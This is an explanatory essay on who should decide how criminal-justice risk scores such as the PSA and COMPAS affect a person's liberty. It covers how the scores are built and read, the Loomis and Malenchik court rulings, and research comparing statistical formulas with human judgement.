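# Who decides when a risk score is applied to a person: officials, tool designers and public authorities in criminal justice

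## What a risk score is and how it becomes a decision

A risk-assessment tool is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, into an estimate of how likely a future event is, such as a new arrest. Judges use these tools when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial or what sentence to pass, and parole boards use them when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms* (Ugwudike, 2025) traces the idea to Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who in 1928 looked for facts that were associated with success or failure on parole and built a scoring method from them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the empirical research, finds that most tools in use still rest on classical statistics. The review could identify only one system in use that was built on advanced machine learning,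 at Pennsylvania's parole board.

A risk score is a tool's output for one person, but it describes a group: how often the predicted event happened among people with similar recorded facts. Turning the score into a decision, such as releasing someone with a weekly phone call, takes further choices by different people. Designers choose what the tool predicts and how it calculates the score. An adopting authority, which may be a legislature, court system, commission or agency, brings the tool into use and attaches consequences to its scores. An official (the judge, parole board member, or police, probation or prison officer who has the case) then decides about the person. The dispute is over which of them should decide what a score means for a person's liberty.

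The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, is a good running example because its makers publish the whole formula. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, developed the PSA, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts use it, publishes the instructions.

### Building the score

Designers start by choosing the outcome that the score will predict. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists three for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). "Failure to appear" means that a person misses a hearing and the court issues a warrant or takes similar action. "New criminal arrest" means any arrest while on release, including one by citation or summons. "New violent criminal arrest" means any such arrest for a violent offence.

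An arrest rate reflects policing as well as conduct, because police make no arrest for many crimes and arrest some people who have committed none, as The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* points out. The same article notes that most people who miss court do so because they forgot, have nobody to mind the children or have no home, rather than to avoid it. The names of outcomes can hide these distinctions. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) called the second PSA outcome "new criminal activity", where the current documents use "arrest". Chohlas-Wood, in an overview for the Brookings Institution, describes it as the risk of a new conviction, which is different from both a new crime and a new arrest.

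Other tools use different outcomes. New York City's pretrial tool is based on how often people return to court, according to *Updating the Data* (2026) by the city's Criminal Justice Agency, which refreshed the tool's data in March 2026. Sentencing tools of the kind Ugwudike describes typically predict reconviction within two years.

The designers then need data on past cases with known outcomes. For the PSA, they used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a study of how the tool performs in New Mexico. Ordinarily, only people whom a court has released can miss a hearing or be arrested again, so Severson and colleagues excluded defendants who stayed in custody throughout. Their rates of missed hearings and new arrests therefore describe released people, under whatever supervision those people had.

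The PSA uses nine factors: age, whether the current offence is violent, pending charges, and six items of criminal and court history. All of them are in existing records. According to Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, this was part of the PSA's appeal to Multnomah County, Oregon, where staff did not manage to reach everyone in the jail for the short interview their previous tool required. Staff time can therefore matter as much as predictive value in determining what a tool leaves out.

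Each factor then gets a weight. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the designers appear to have used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor changes the odds of an event, and to have rounded the results to whole numbers. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each factor, so anyone can work through a case. For example, a 22-year-old man arrested for a non-violent offence might have a charge pending from an earlier arrest, one past misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing in the last two years.

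- Failure to appear: 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing make 4 out of a possible 7, which converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.
- New criminal arrest: 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing make 7 out of 13, which converts to a score of 5.
- New violent criminal arrest: 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction make 2 out of 7. The violence flag needs 4, so he has no flag.

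If he had been arrested after his twenty-third birthday, he would have had 5 points for new arrest instead of 7, which convert to a score of 4. No local court chose that age cutoff. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), users must calculate the three scores from the nine factors, report them separately, and never work them out by hand.

To turn a score of 5 into a probability, somebody has to count what happened to people with that score, and the result varies by place. In the two New Mexico districts that Severson and colleagues could analyse, about 37% of people with this man's failure-to-appear score missed court, and 34% of those with his arrest score had a new arrest or charge. Among people with the top score of 6 for failure to appear, 51.5% missed court in New Mexico and 43.2% in Multnomah County. For a 6 on new arrest, the rates were 40.4% and 32.4%.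 Some of the gap arises because the New Mexico cases were all felonies and because Lovins and Magnuson, in Multnomah County, counted only new arrests that led to a jail booking.

Designers usually also group scores into bands and give each band one label. The PSA puts 3 and 4 failure-to-appear points together because its developers found no discernible difference between the people who had them. Labeling the bands is riskier than grouping the scores, because readers can misinterpret a label. The federal courts' pretrial tool sorts people into levels 1 to 5. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of people at level 5, the highest, face a new charge while on release, but a reader might easily take that level to mean an 80 to 100% chance of trouble.

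### From the score to what happens

The PSA does not include instructions for what to do with a score of 5. Each place writes its own decision table, a grid that links scores to treatment. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* assigns this job to a local policy team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, pretrial staff, police and others. The team writes a release level into each box of a six-by-six grid of the two six-point scores, then lists the conditions for each level. In Multnomah County, level 0 means release with no reporting, level 1 a phone call once a month, level 2 a call every other week, level 3 a weekly call, and the highest level a weekly call with perhaps one visit a month.

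Some other counties fill in the same grid differently. Severson and colleagues note that identical scores can bring different conditions in different places, depending on local policy, resources and preferences. This stage is therefore policy, and professionals who work on it disagree about whether the table should ever point to detention. The guide leaves detention out, on the ground that the law settles who is eligible for it and that the table matters only once a judge has decided to release. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, publishes a sample table that presumes detention for violent felony charges. Professionals also disagree about whether a serious charge should move a person up the grid. *Best Practices in Pretrial* (2021), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, recommended that courts drop charge-based "bump-ups". The guide, from the same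 organisation, accepts that many places want them, because a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low.

A judge then makes the decision. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) describes a typical San Francisco case, in which court staff enter the nine facts, the software calculates the scores, and the judge sees them alongside everything judges saw before the tool was introduced. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference between tool and judge in symbols. The tool's estimate is f(X), where X is the recorded facts and f is the formula. The judge's estimate is g(X, U, ε), where U is informative facts that nobody recorded for the tool, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. The judge may also consider aims other than prediction, such as deterrence and retribution.

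An override occurs when a judge departs from the band or treatment that the tool or table indicates. Chohlas-Wood says judges can disregard the PSA framework's recommendations if these seem too strict or too lax. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research prefers to call the conditions in the grid "presumptive" rather than recommended. They are what local policymakers think right for a typical person with those scores, and they give the judge a starting point. The judge should then consider the charge, what the lawyers and any victims say, and the person's work, schooling, family and housing. But the organization also advises in its guide that exceptions be kept few, or they "may overshadow the rule". These two pieces of advice are in tension, and much of the argument about who should decide is about how much weight to give each.

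### What "40%" means

The arithmetic is easier to see in an invented group of 1,000 defendants, sorted by some tool into four bands.

| Predicted rate | People | Expected to have the event | Expected not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 25% | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 270 | 730 |

Suppose the event is a missed hearing and a woman falls in the 40% band. This means that about 80 of the 200 people with records like hers will miss a hearing. The figure does not show whether she will be one of them, why she would miss court, or whether a text message the day before would get her there. Lovins and Magnuson go further and deny that the PSA gives any single person's probability at all. Statisticians and philosophers disagree on this point.

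The 40% can be checked only against the whole group, because either outcome in her own case is compatible with it. If close to 80 of the 200 miss court, the tool is calibrated for that band, meaning that the predicted rate matches the observed one. The percentages can't be taken at face value without calibration, but calibration alone is easy to achieve. A tool that gave all 1,000 people 27% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help tell them apart. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that very few validation studies report calibration measures. The PSA is harder still for a court to check, because its scores run from 1 to 6 and give no percentage. According to the guide to the decision table, a place adopting the tool will not know its own rates at first.

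If someone sets a cut-off at 40% and calls everyone at or above it "high risk", 300 people get that label, of whom 140 will have the event. The other 160 are false positives, people labelled high risk who will not have the event. The cut-off also misses 130 people who fall below it but will have the event. Raising the cut-off to 60% reduces the false positives to 40 but increases the number missed to 210. Lowering it to 25% reduces the number missed to 30 but increases the false positives to 460. The tool's estimates are the same in all three cases. Where to set the cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as normative, not empirical.

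Counting correct predictions does not settle where to set the cut-off either. A rule that labelled nobody high risk would classify 730 of the 1,000 people correctly, while the 40% cut-off classifies only 710 correctly.

Researchers therefore like the area under the curve (AUC), which needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. The invented group has 270 × 730 = 197,100 such pairs. The person who has the event is in the higher band in 114,000 of them, and the two share a band in 50,100, which count half. The AUC is therefore (114,000 + 25,050) / 197,100, or about 0.71. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

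Real tools do about as well as this or somewhat worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 in a systematic review of six pretrial tools. For nine sentencing tools, the range was 0.42 to 0.82, which includes results worse than chance; in studies of more than 500 people, it was 0.57 to 0.75. In New Mexico, the PSA reached 0.713 for failure to appear, 0.678 for new arrests and 0.584 for the violence flag; in Multnomah County, the figures were 0.633, 0.658 and 0.524. An AUC of 0.62 counts as "acceptable" on the scale that Lovins and Magnuson use but as poor on the one that Severson and colleagues use. Even with an AUC near the top of the pretrial range, like the 0.71 of the invented group, a "high risk" label can be wrong about more than half of the people who get it.

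### Three things "individualise" can mean

Everyone in this debate wants individual treatment, and they do not all want the same thing.

One meaning is a more specific estimate. Suppose that of the 200 people at 40%, 100 have a stable address and 30 of them miss court, while the other 100 have no stable address and 50 of them miss court. A tool that records addresses can give an estimate of 30% or 50% instead of 40%. The woman in the example gets a figure that fits her circumstances more closely, but it is still the rate for a group, though a smaller one.

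A decision can also be individualised in the sense that the decision-maker considers all the relevant facts about the person, including facts the tool does not record. If a judge takes into account that the woman missed her last hearing because she was in hospital, the judge has individualised the decision in this sense, even if no percentage changes.

"Individualized" can also refer to what is done to the person, such as sending one defendant a reminder and giving another a curfew. Utah Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix*, which a county there uses, says that conditions should be "individualized based on the PSA scores". Conditions can then differ from person to person, but two people with the same scores would get the same conditions, without anyone having to ask about the hospital.

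People who use "individualised" in different senses can fail to address each other's arguments, as happened in a Wisconsin case. A judge there sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Loomis complained that his sentence was not individualised because it drew on how groups of people had behaved. The state's supreme court answered, as Chohlas-Wood summarises it, that the score had not been the sole basis of the decision. That did not address his objection to the kind of evidence used, because a judge can consider other evidence and still rely on a group rate.

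### Formal and effective authority

On paper, it is often clear who decides. Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024), a reference sheet for judges in New Orleans, calls the decision table "an additional tool" and says that judicial officers will continue to make these decisions. Judicial officers therefore have formal authority, the legal right to make the decision. Others can still hold effective authority, which is actual influence on the outcome.

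In England and Wales, a probation officer writes a pre-sentence report that includes risk scores and proposes a sentence, but the judge is free to pass a different one. Ugwudike cites official figures for 2022 showing that judges imposed immediate prison in 89% of the cases where these reports proposed it. This figure may overstate the officers' influence, because they may propose prison mainly where any judge would impose it. It also covers the officer's proposal, not the score inside the report. Measuring how much a score changes decisions requires knowing what the same judges would have decided without it.

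Some influence on a decision is clear without statistics because it changes what information reaches the judge. Multnomah County scores the PSA's violence flag but leaves it out of the judge's report. Lovins and Magnuson think this is sensible because 10.1% of flagged people had a new arrest for violence, against 5.8% of the rest, and the flag was hardly better than chance at separating defendants who had such an arrest from those who did not. The court and its partner agencies, not the judge at the hearing, made that choice in advance for every case. The clerk who enters a criminal record also influences what reaches the judge, as does whoever decided that the tool should stop treating defendants as young at 23.

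There are four main answers to who should decide. The first is that the official handling the case should, because they can weigh facts about the person that no tool records. The second is that designers should build the decision into the tool before any case arises, so that the same recorded facts always lead to the same result. The third is that a public authority should set the cut-offs and consequences, because these trade some people's liberty against other people's safety. The fourth, unlike the others, is that statistics about a group should not be used to decide what happens to a person, whoever applies them.

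## The view that the judge or officer should decide what a score means for one person

One argument for leaving the decision with the official is that the official may know relevant facts that a tool does not record. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed it to help custody officers choose people for a scheme that defers their prosecution while they get help with problems such as addiction. At the time, HART used only the force's own records, not those of neighbouring forces or the Police National Computer. An officer might have that missing information, and might also know about the person's job, family and mental health, how well earlier help had worked, and the victim's situation.

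One reply is that designers should add the missing facts. Oswald cites two psychologists, Grove and Meehl, who argued in 1996 that if a clinician beats a formula by knowing more, the remedy is to improve the formula. She accepts the evidence that statistical methods do better than people when both have the same data, but she expects tools in public services always to have limited data. Turning a family relationship into a data field loses information, and sooner or later a case will involve a relevant fact that no designer planned for. A field for hospital stays would help the woman who missed her hearing because she was in hospital, but not a defendant who missed his because he was giving evidence in another court.

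Officials also have to decide something that a risk score does not measure. In England, a custody officer must release a person after charge unless there are reasonable grounds for believing detention is necessary for a purpose such as preventing an offence. A 40% chance of reoffending is relevant but does not settle whether detention is necessary, because a curfew or a place in drug treatment might be enough. For the same reason, a bad outcome does not prove the official was wrong. Oswald imagines a woman whom the tool rates as medium risk but who has strong family ties and a plan to deal with her drug problem, so an officer grants her bail. If she reoffends, the decision may still have been reasonable given what the officer knew.

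Binns (2022) makes a more philosophical case for this position in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can provide it. If he is right, a tool cannot provide individual justice however many factors it includes, because its result is still a group rate. Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that courts have traditionally tried to understand the actual person through careful evaluation, while the authority of predictive algorithms rests on facts about populations.

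Judges generalise too. A judge who releases a man because he has a steady job is probably assuming that people with steady jobs tend to come back to court. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about exceptions. A person can notice that a generalisation does not fit the case at hand, while a fixed formula can account for an exception only if its designers foresaw it. But one judge may notice an exception that another misses, and Binns counts such uneven application among the challenges to his own view.

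### A hearing and reasons

A second argument would hold even if officials predicted no better than the tool. Someone who may lose their liberty should be able to make their case to a person who can act on it, and then learn the reasons for the decision. If the official has to follow the score, the person can correct the recorded facts at the hearing but cannot argue that those facts should lead to a different decision. The official also can give no reason beyond the score.

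English law partly supports this view. Oswald explains that people must know the "gist" of the case against them in time to answer it. English judges have never imposed a general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, but the case for reasons is strongest where liberty is at stake. In *Doody*, a case about how the Home Secretary set minimum prison terms, the judges ruled that he had to show "how his mind is working". Oswald argues that an official who uses an algorithm should have to meet the same standard.

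Two statisticians, Berk and Bleich, have asked what a judge would do with an explanation of why a tool forecast high or low risk. Oswald answers that the judge would use it to look for mistakes, such as training the tool on people unlike the defendant. Publishing the tool's workings would not be enough. HART has more than 4.2 million decision points, each dependent on the ones before it, so a defendant who received all of them would still not know what had counted against him.

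*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes a growing tendency in European and American law to treat a human decision as a right, though no jurisdiction has defined that right precisely. A human decision is worth very little to the person, however, if the human merely passes on a score.

### The rules against handing over a decision

English public law also limits how far officials may defer to anyone or anything else. Two rules apply when Parliament gives a public body discretion, meaning a power to choose according to the circumstances. The rule against improper delegation stops the body from letting someone else make the decision. Oswald's examples include a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. The rule against fettering allows the body to have a policy, but the body must still consider individual cases and be willing to listen to someone who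 claims to be an exception.

Oswald applies both rules to algorithms. If a police force builds its own tool and its officers follow the results without thinking, the force may have fettered its discretion. If an outside company developed or runs the tool, the force may have delegated the decision unlawfully. In both cases the officer still signs the form, but legality depends on who actually exercised the discretion. She suggests that public bodies should not use an algorithm in a discretionary process if it prevents officials from considering unforeseen relevant facts, or if parts of the decision cannot properly be coded.

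A related rule requires officials to consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones, but lawyers and statisticians can mean different things by "relevant". Berk has written that if shoe size helped to predict reoffending, a tool could include it, regardless of why it helped. A lawyer would ask whether an officer deciding without the tool could consider shoe size. If not, it is hard to see why the officer could consider it through a score. Oswald thinks judges would probably accept most factors that have an explainable link to the purpose of the decision, so this rule is more likely to exclude odd predictors than risk scores in general.

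These rules offer only limited support for leaving the decision to officials. Oswald predicted in 2018 that someone would bring such a challenge, but did not report that anyone had won one. The rule against fettering also allows general policies, so a decision table can set the usual release conditions if officials can depart from it and will hear reasons for doing so. Both rules protect discretion that officials already have, but they do not show that the law should have given it to them, and a legislature could take it away.

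### State v. Loomis

American judges have approached the problem through due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, as in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the other three charges were dismissed but "read in", which meant the judge could still consider them.

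Loomis's pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to give scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending, and Loomis was in the high range on all three. In the same report, the state's Department of Corrections warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were relevant to the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history on supervision and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years in total.

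Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that the judge could not know whether it compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge refused. He said he had used COMPAS to corroborate what he had already found and would have passed the same sentence without it.

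On appeal, Loomis made three due process claims.

Loomis first argued that he could not check the accuracy of the information used to sentence him, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. The justices replied that he could check the inputs. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including one that gave him 12 previous arrests, and he could argue that the resulting scores were wrong. This check was limited, because he could correct the number of arrests but could not find out how much each arrest had added to his score.

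The second claim was that a sentence based on group data was not individualised. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that using the score might be unconstitutional if it were the determinative factor. The justices noted that a person with no violent offence could still score medium or high for violence if he was young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and had done badly on supervision. The Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the justices likewise expected judges to use discretion in assessing each defendant's score. They thought that a score used this way would give the judge fuller information and so help to individualise the sentence.

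Loomis also objected that COMPAS considered his sex. The two sides could not agree on how it did so, because the formula was secret. The justices held that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex. They did not decide whether using sex violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because he had not brought that claim.

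All seven justices upheld the sentence, and the opinion set limits for future cases. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may a score be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community. A judge who considers COMPAS must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that includes the scores must list these limits and give five written warnings:

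- Northpointe has used its trade secret to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has finished validating it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
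- Its makers developed it for corrections staff to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison, but may use it as one factor in deciding whether that person could safely stay in the community. In Loomis's case these were nearly the same decision, because ruling out probation meant sending him to prison. Whether a use is permitted therefore depends mainly on how much weight the judge gives the score.

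### Malenchik v. State

Six years earlier, the Indiana Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion with fewer reservations in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property, admitted that he was a habitual offender, and was sentenced to six years, two of them suspended. His pre-sentence report included a high-risk score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers criminal history, work, family, friends, leisure, attitudes and other areas. A second test indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The judge mentioned both results twice at the hearing, and Malenchik argued that the judge had wrongly treated them as a reason for a longer sentence.

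Indiana judges weigh aggravating and mitigating circumstances in setting a sentence, and the justices held that an LSI-R score is neither. This was partly because a probation officer has to judge such things as how much a person's attitudes or use of free time need to improve, and the sentencing judge may see the same evidence differently. The score therefore should not determine the length of a sentence. Judges may use it to decide whether to suspend part of the sentence, what a probation programme should include and whether to choose a treatment programme instead.

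This rule can also work against defendants. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010), a digest of a case decided the same day as *Malenchik*, concerns a man convicted of child molesting who wanted his relatively low LSI-R score to count in his favour. Under the rule, the court could not treat the score as a mitigating circumstance. But the *Malenchik* opinion allows a defendant to use a good result to argue for a suspended sentence or better conditions.

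The two courts differed in how much they trusted the tools. The Indiana Supreme Court found the LSI-R reliable enough to consider, encouraged judges to use it, and left its weight to their "sound discernment and discretion". It also rejected the Indiana Court of Appeals' view, in *Rhodes v. State* (2008), that scoring models undercut a judge's duty to craft an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required warnings about a tool whose formula it could not examine. Both courts relied on judges to treat the score as one piece of information among many as a safeguard, but neither examined whether judges do this.

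### Whether anyone can check that a score was not decisive

Accounts of the Loomis hearing show how hard it can be to establish how a judge used a score. The trial judge named the COMPAS risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. The Wisconsin justices concluded that he had given it "little or no weight", and Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that he had merely mentioned it in passing. But *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a note on the case by the Wisconsin State Public Defender, says he relied on it. In *Malenchik*, the transcript lacked punctuation, and the justices could not tell whether the trial judge had said that the tests showed a high risk of reoffending or a need for treatment.

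The trial judge's assurance that he would have passed the same sentence anyway does not settle whether the score influenced him. He may have been sincere, but he had to imagine a hearing without the score after he had seen it and Loomis had challenged him about it. Its influence is especially hard to detect here because the score agreed with the rest of the evidence.

When a score agrees with a judge's own view, the evidence can also look stronger than it is. According to Northpointe's guide, as reported in the Wisconsin opinion, the risk scores are based largely on criminal history. A judge who looks at 12 arrests and is then reassured by a high score may be counting some of the same arrests twice. The Indiana justices did not object to a score that overlaps with other evidence, since pre-sentence reports often contain repetition. But a judge can recognise a repeated conviction and discount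 it, whereas nobody outside Northpointe could tell how much of Loomis's score repeated his record.

The same secrecy makes it hard to follow the instruction to use discretion on each score. If a defendant has just found a steady job, the judge should perhaps lower his estimated risk, but not if the tool has already counted his employment. Without the formula, the judge cannot know whether it has. The warning about minority defendants is similarly hard to apply, because a judge cannot learn from it whether this defendant's score is too high or by how much. The Wisconsin court left these adjustments to the judge without explaining how to make them. With a published formula like the PSA's, a judge could see how many points a missed hearing had added and discount them if the defendant had been in hospital.

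Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, acknowledged that the justices did not understand COMPAS well. They had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe on the tool's history and accuracy. A trial judge with a full list of cases and a page of warnings seems unlikely to understand it better. Solove and Matsumi (2024) observe that people are often bad at reviewing the output of algorithms. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

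Defenders of discretion reply that nobody can see into a judge's mind, and that the law has always dealt with this by requiring reasons and allowing appeals. A judge might be swayed by a newspaper campaign or a defendant's manner, but courts don't take decisions away from judges for that reason. Oswald concedes that the reasons people give afterwards may only partly match their real ones, but she points out that appeals, rules of evidence and argument between opposing lawyers exist partly to deal with this. Abrahamson wanted to strengthen the check by requiring judges to discuss on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any tool they consider. Appeal judges could then review that explanation, and the defendant could challenge it.

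This reply is right about the cruder mistakes. After *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge who gave a high score as the only reason for sending someone to prison would be breaking a clear rule, and an appeal could correct it. Appeal judges are much less able to detect when a score has tipped a close decision or added a year to a sentence. They presume that a sentence is reasonable, and the defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sentencing judge relied on an improper factor. Loomis's serious crimes and long record could have supported many different sentences below the maximum of seventeen and a half years. Appeal judges can establish that these reasons were enough to justify his sentence, but not that he would have received it without the score.

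A more direct check would be for judges to write down a provisional sentence before they see the score, then explain any change. Neither court required this. It would show how much the score influenced the judge in a particular case, but not whether the change was an improvement. It also would not answer the objection that careful discretion cannot make up for a tool that measures the wrong thing. That objection is one reason some people want to settle these questions before any case reaches a judge.

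## The view that the answer should be fixed in the tool before any case arises

People who want to fix the answer in advance would have designers choose the facts and weights once, to a standard set by law, and have officials follow the result in all but a few cases. A formula gives two people with the same recorded facts the same score, no matter which official is on duty or how tired that official is. Researchers can also test it on thousands of old cases before any court relies on it, which they cannot do with a judge's intuition.

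Neither advantage would matter much if officials usually improved on the formula. The case for fixing the answer early therefore depends heavily on the claim that people who adjust a good formula case by case tend to make it less accurate. The evidence for that claim starts with comparisons of formulas and human judgement, many of them from outside criminal justice.

### Formulas against judgement

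Grove and Meehl distinguished two ways of forecasting behaviour. A statistical method uses an equation, graph or table to arrive at a probability or expected value, while a clinical method relies on an impression someone forms in their head. As far as they knew, the earliest comparison of the two was Ernest Burgess's 1928 study for the Illinois parole board.

In 1943, Sarbin published a comparison of two forecasts of the first-quarter marks of 162 first-year university students. One came from an equation that used only high-school rank and score on a college aptitude test. The other came from the university's counsellors, who also had achievement and personality tests, interview notes and their own impressions. The equation did slightly better. The legal scholar Tatiana Cutts points out in *Supervising Automated Decisions*, her chapter in *Money, Power, and AI* (edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute,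 2023), that the equation's two variables accounted for 31% of the variation in the students' marks but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' forecasts. The counsellors had given those two variables too much weight and had made no systematic use of their other information.

The margin was small, and Sarbin reached his verdict partly because two numbers are much more economical than an interview. He also recognised that marks measure academic achievement imperfectly. But other researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. Conrad and Satter, for example, compared interviewers with an equation based on two tests at a naval school for electricians, and the equation again did better.

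Paul Meehl, a psychologist, brought such studies together in a book in 1954. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, he concluded that they strongly favoured statistical methods. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, single out his distinction between gathering facts and combining them, which is important for courts. Meehl could accept that a probation officer may be the only person who can find out that a defendant has started drug treatment. But he argued that once the officer has recorded the fact, a formula will usually weigh it against the others at least as well as the officer can.

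*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later meta-analysis that pooled the results of many more studies, found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a summary of 136 studies, which reports that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of them. So neither method had a clear advantage in roughly half of the studies. These counts show that a formula seldom does worse than a clinician, though not that it always does better. Formulas are also cheaper and more consistent.

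Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, examined 67 studies from 56 years of research and also found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate overall. The gap can matter more than "somewhat" suggests. In *Preventive Justice*, a defence of risk-assessment tools, the legal scholar Slobogin (2021) highlights their finding that, in 1,000 predictions of violence, a statistical method should identify 90 more violent people than clinicians would. Giving the clinicians more information than the formula had did not reverse the result.

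People can sometimes match a tool. Slobogin discusses a 2018 experiment in which Dressel and Farid asked members of the public to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants. The participants were right about 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. But the descriptions contained only a few facts, all good predictors, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues later withheld that feedback, people did much worse than a statistical tool, and with fuller descriptions they did barely better than chance. The participants were lay volunteers, not judges, but judges have long files and almost never get such feedback, so their situation is closer to the second experiment.

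### Broken legs

Meehl did not think that the formula should always win. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the equation, because we don't need data to know that a broken leg will probably keep him at home. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the researchers may never have come across one in their data.

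Meehl worried that people who are free to make exceptions find far more cases as clear as a broken leg than there are. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and the effect on the outcome is close to certain. Neither is true of a defendant's surly manner, though it may seem just as decisive to someone who meets him face to face.

The extra exceptions can quickly cause more errors than the justified ones prevent, as the invented group of defendants from earlier shows. In that group, 300 people each had a 10% chance of missing court. The formula predicts that all of them will attend, which is correct for 270. Suppose that three of the 30 who will miss court are in hospital, and an official who knows this changes those three predictions. Now 273 are correct. The official then changes 30 more on a hunch. Even if the hunch is fairly good and 10 of those 30 do miss court, the official gains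 10 correct predictions and loses 20. That leaves 263, fewer than the 270 the formula got right alone.

If both kinds of mistake matter equally, reversing a prediction helps only when the official is right more than half the time. The official's hunch was informative, because the people it applied to missed court at over three times the usual rate. The official should have used it to raise the estimated risk for these people from 10% to about 33%, not to predict that all of them would miss court.

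Slobogin gives two reasons to expect bad exceptions in criminal justice in particular. First, officials may count the same facts twice, as may have happened with the arrests in *Loomis*. A judge might see a low score but raise the estimate because of two earlier offences that the score already includes. Second, officials are more likely to be blamed for releasing someone who commits a crime than for detaining someone who would have done no harm, because hardly anyone finds out about the second mistake. Officials who worry about their own position will therefore tend to adjust upwards, and he cites several studies of real overrides in which they did.

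### Why discretion cannot repair a bad tool

When judges have doubts about a tool, they may keep it and tell officials to be careful, as the Wisconsin justices did in *Loomis*. Cutts thinks this is wrong whether or not the doubts are justified. If the tool makes fewer mistakes than unaided officials and distributes them at least as fairly between groups, officials who substitute their own estimates will make the results worse overall. If the tool does worse, officials should work without it until someone systematically revises it, because she thinks they can't meaningfully correct for its flaws case by case.

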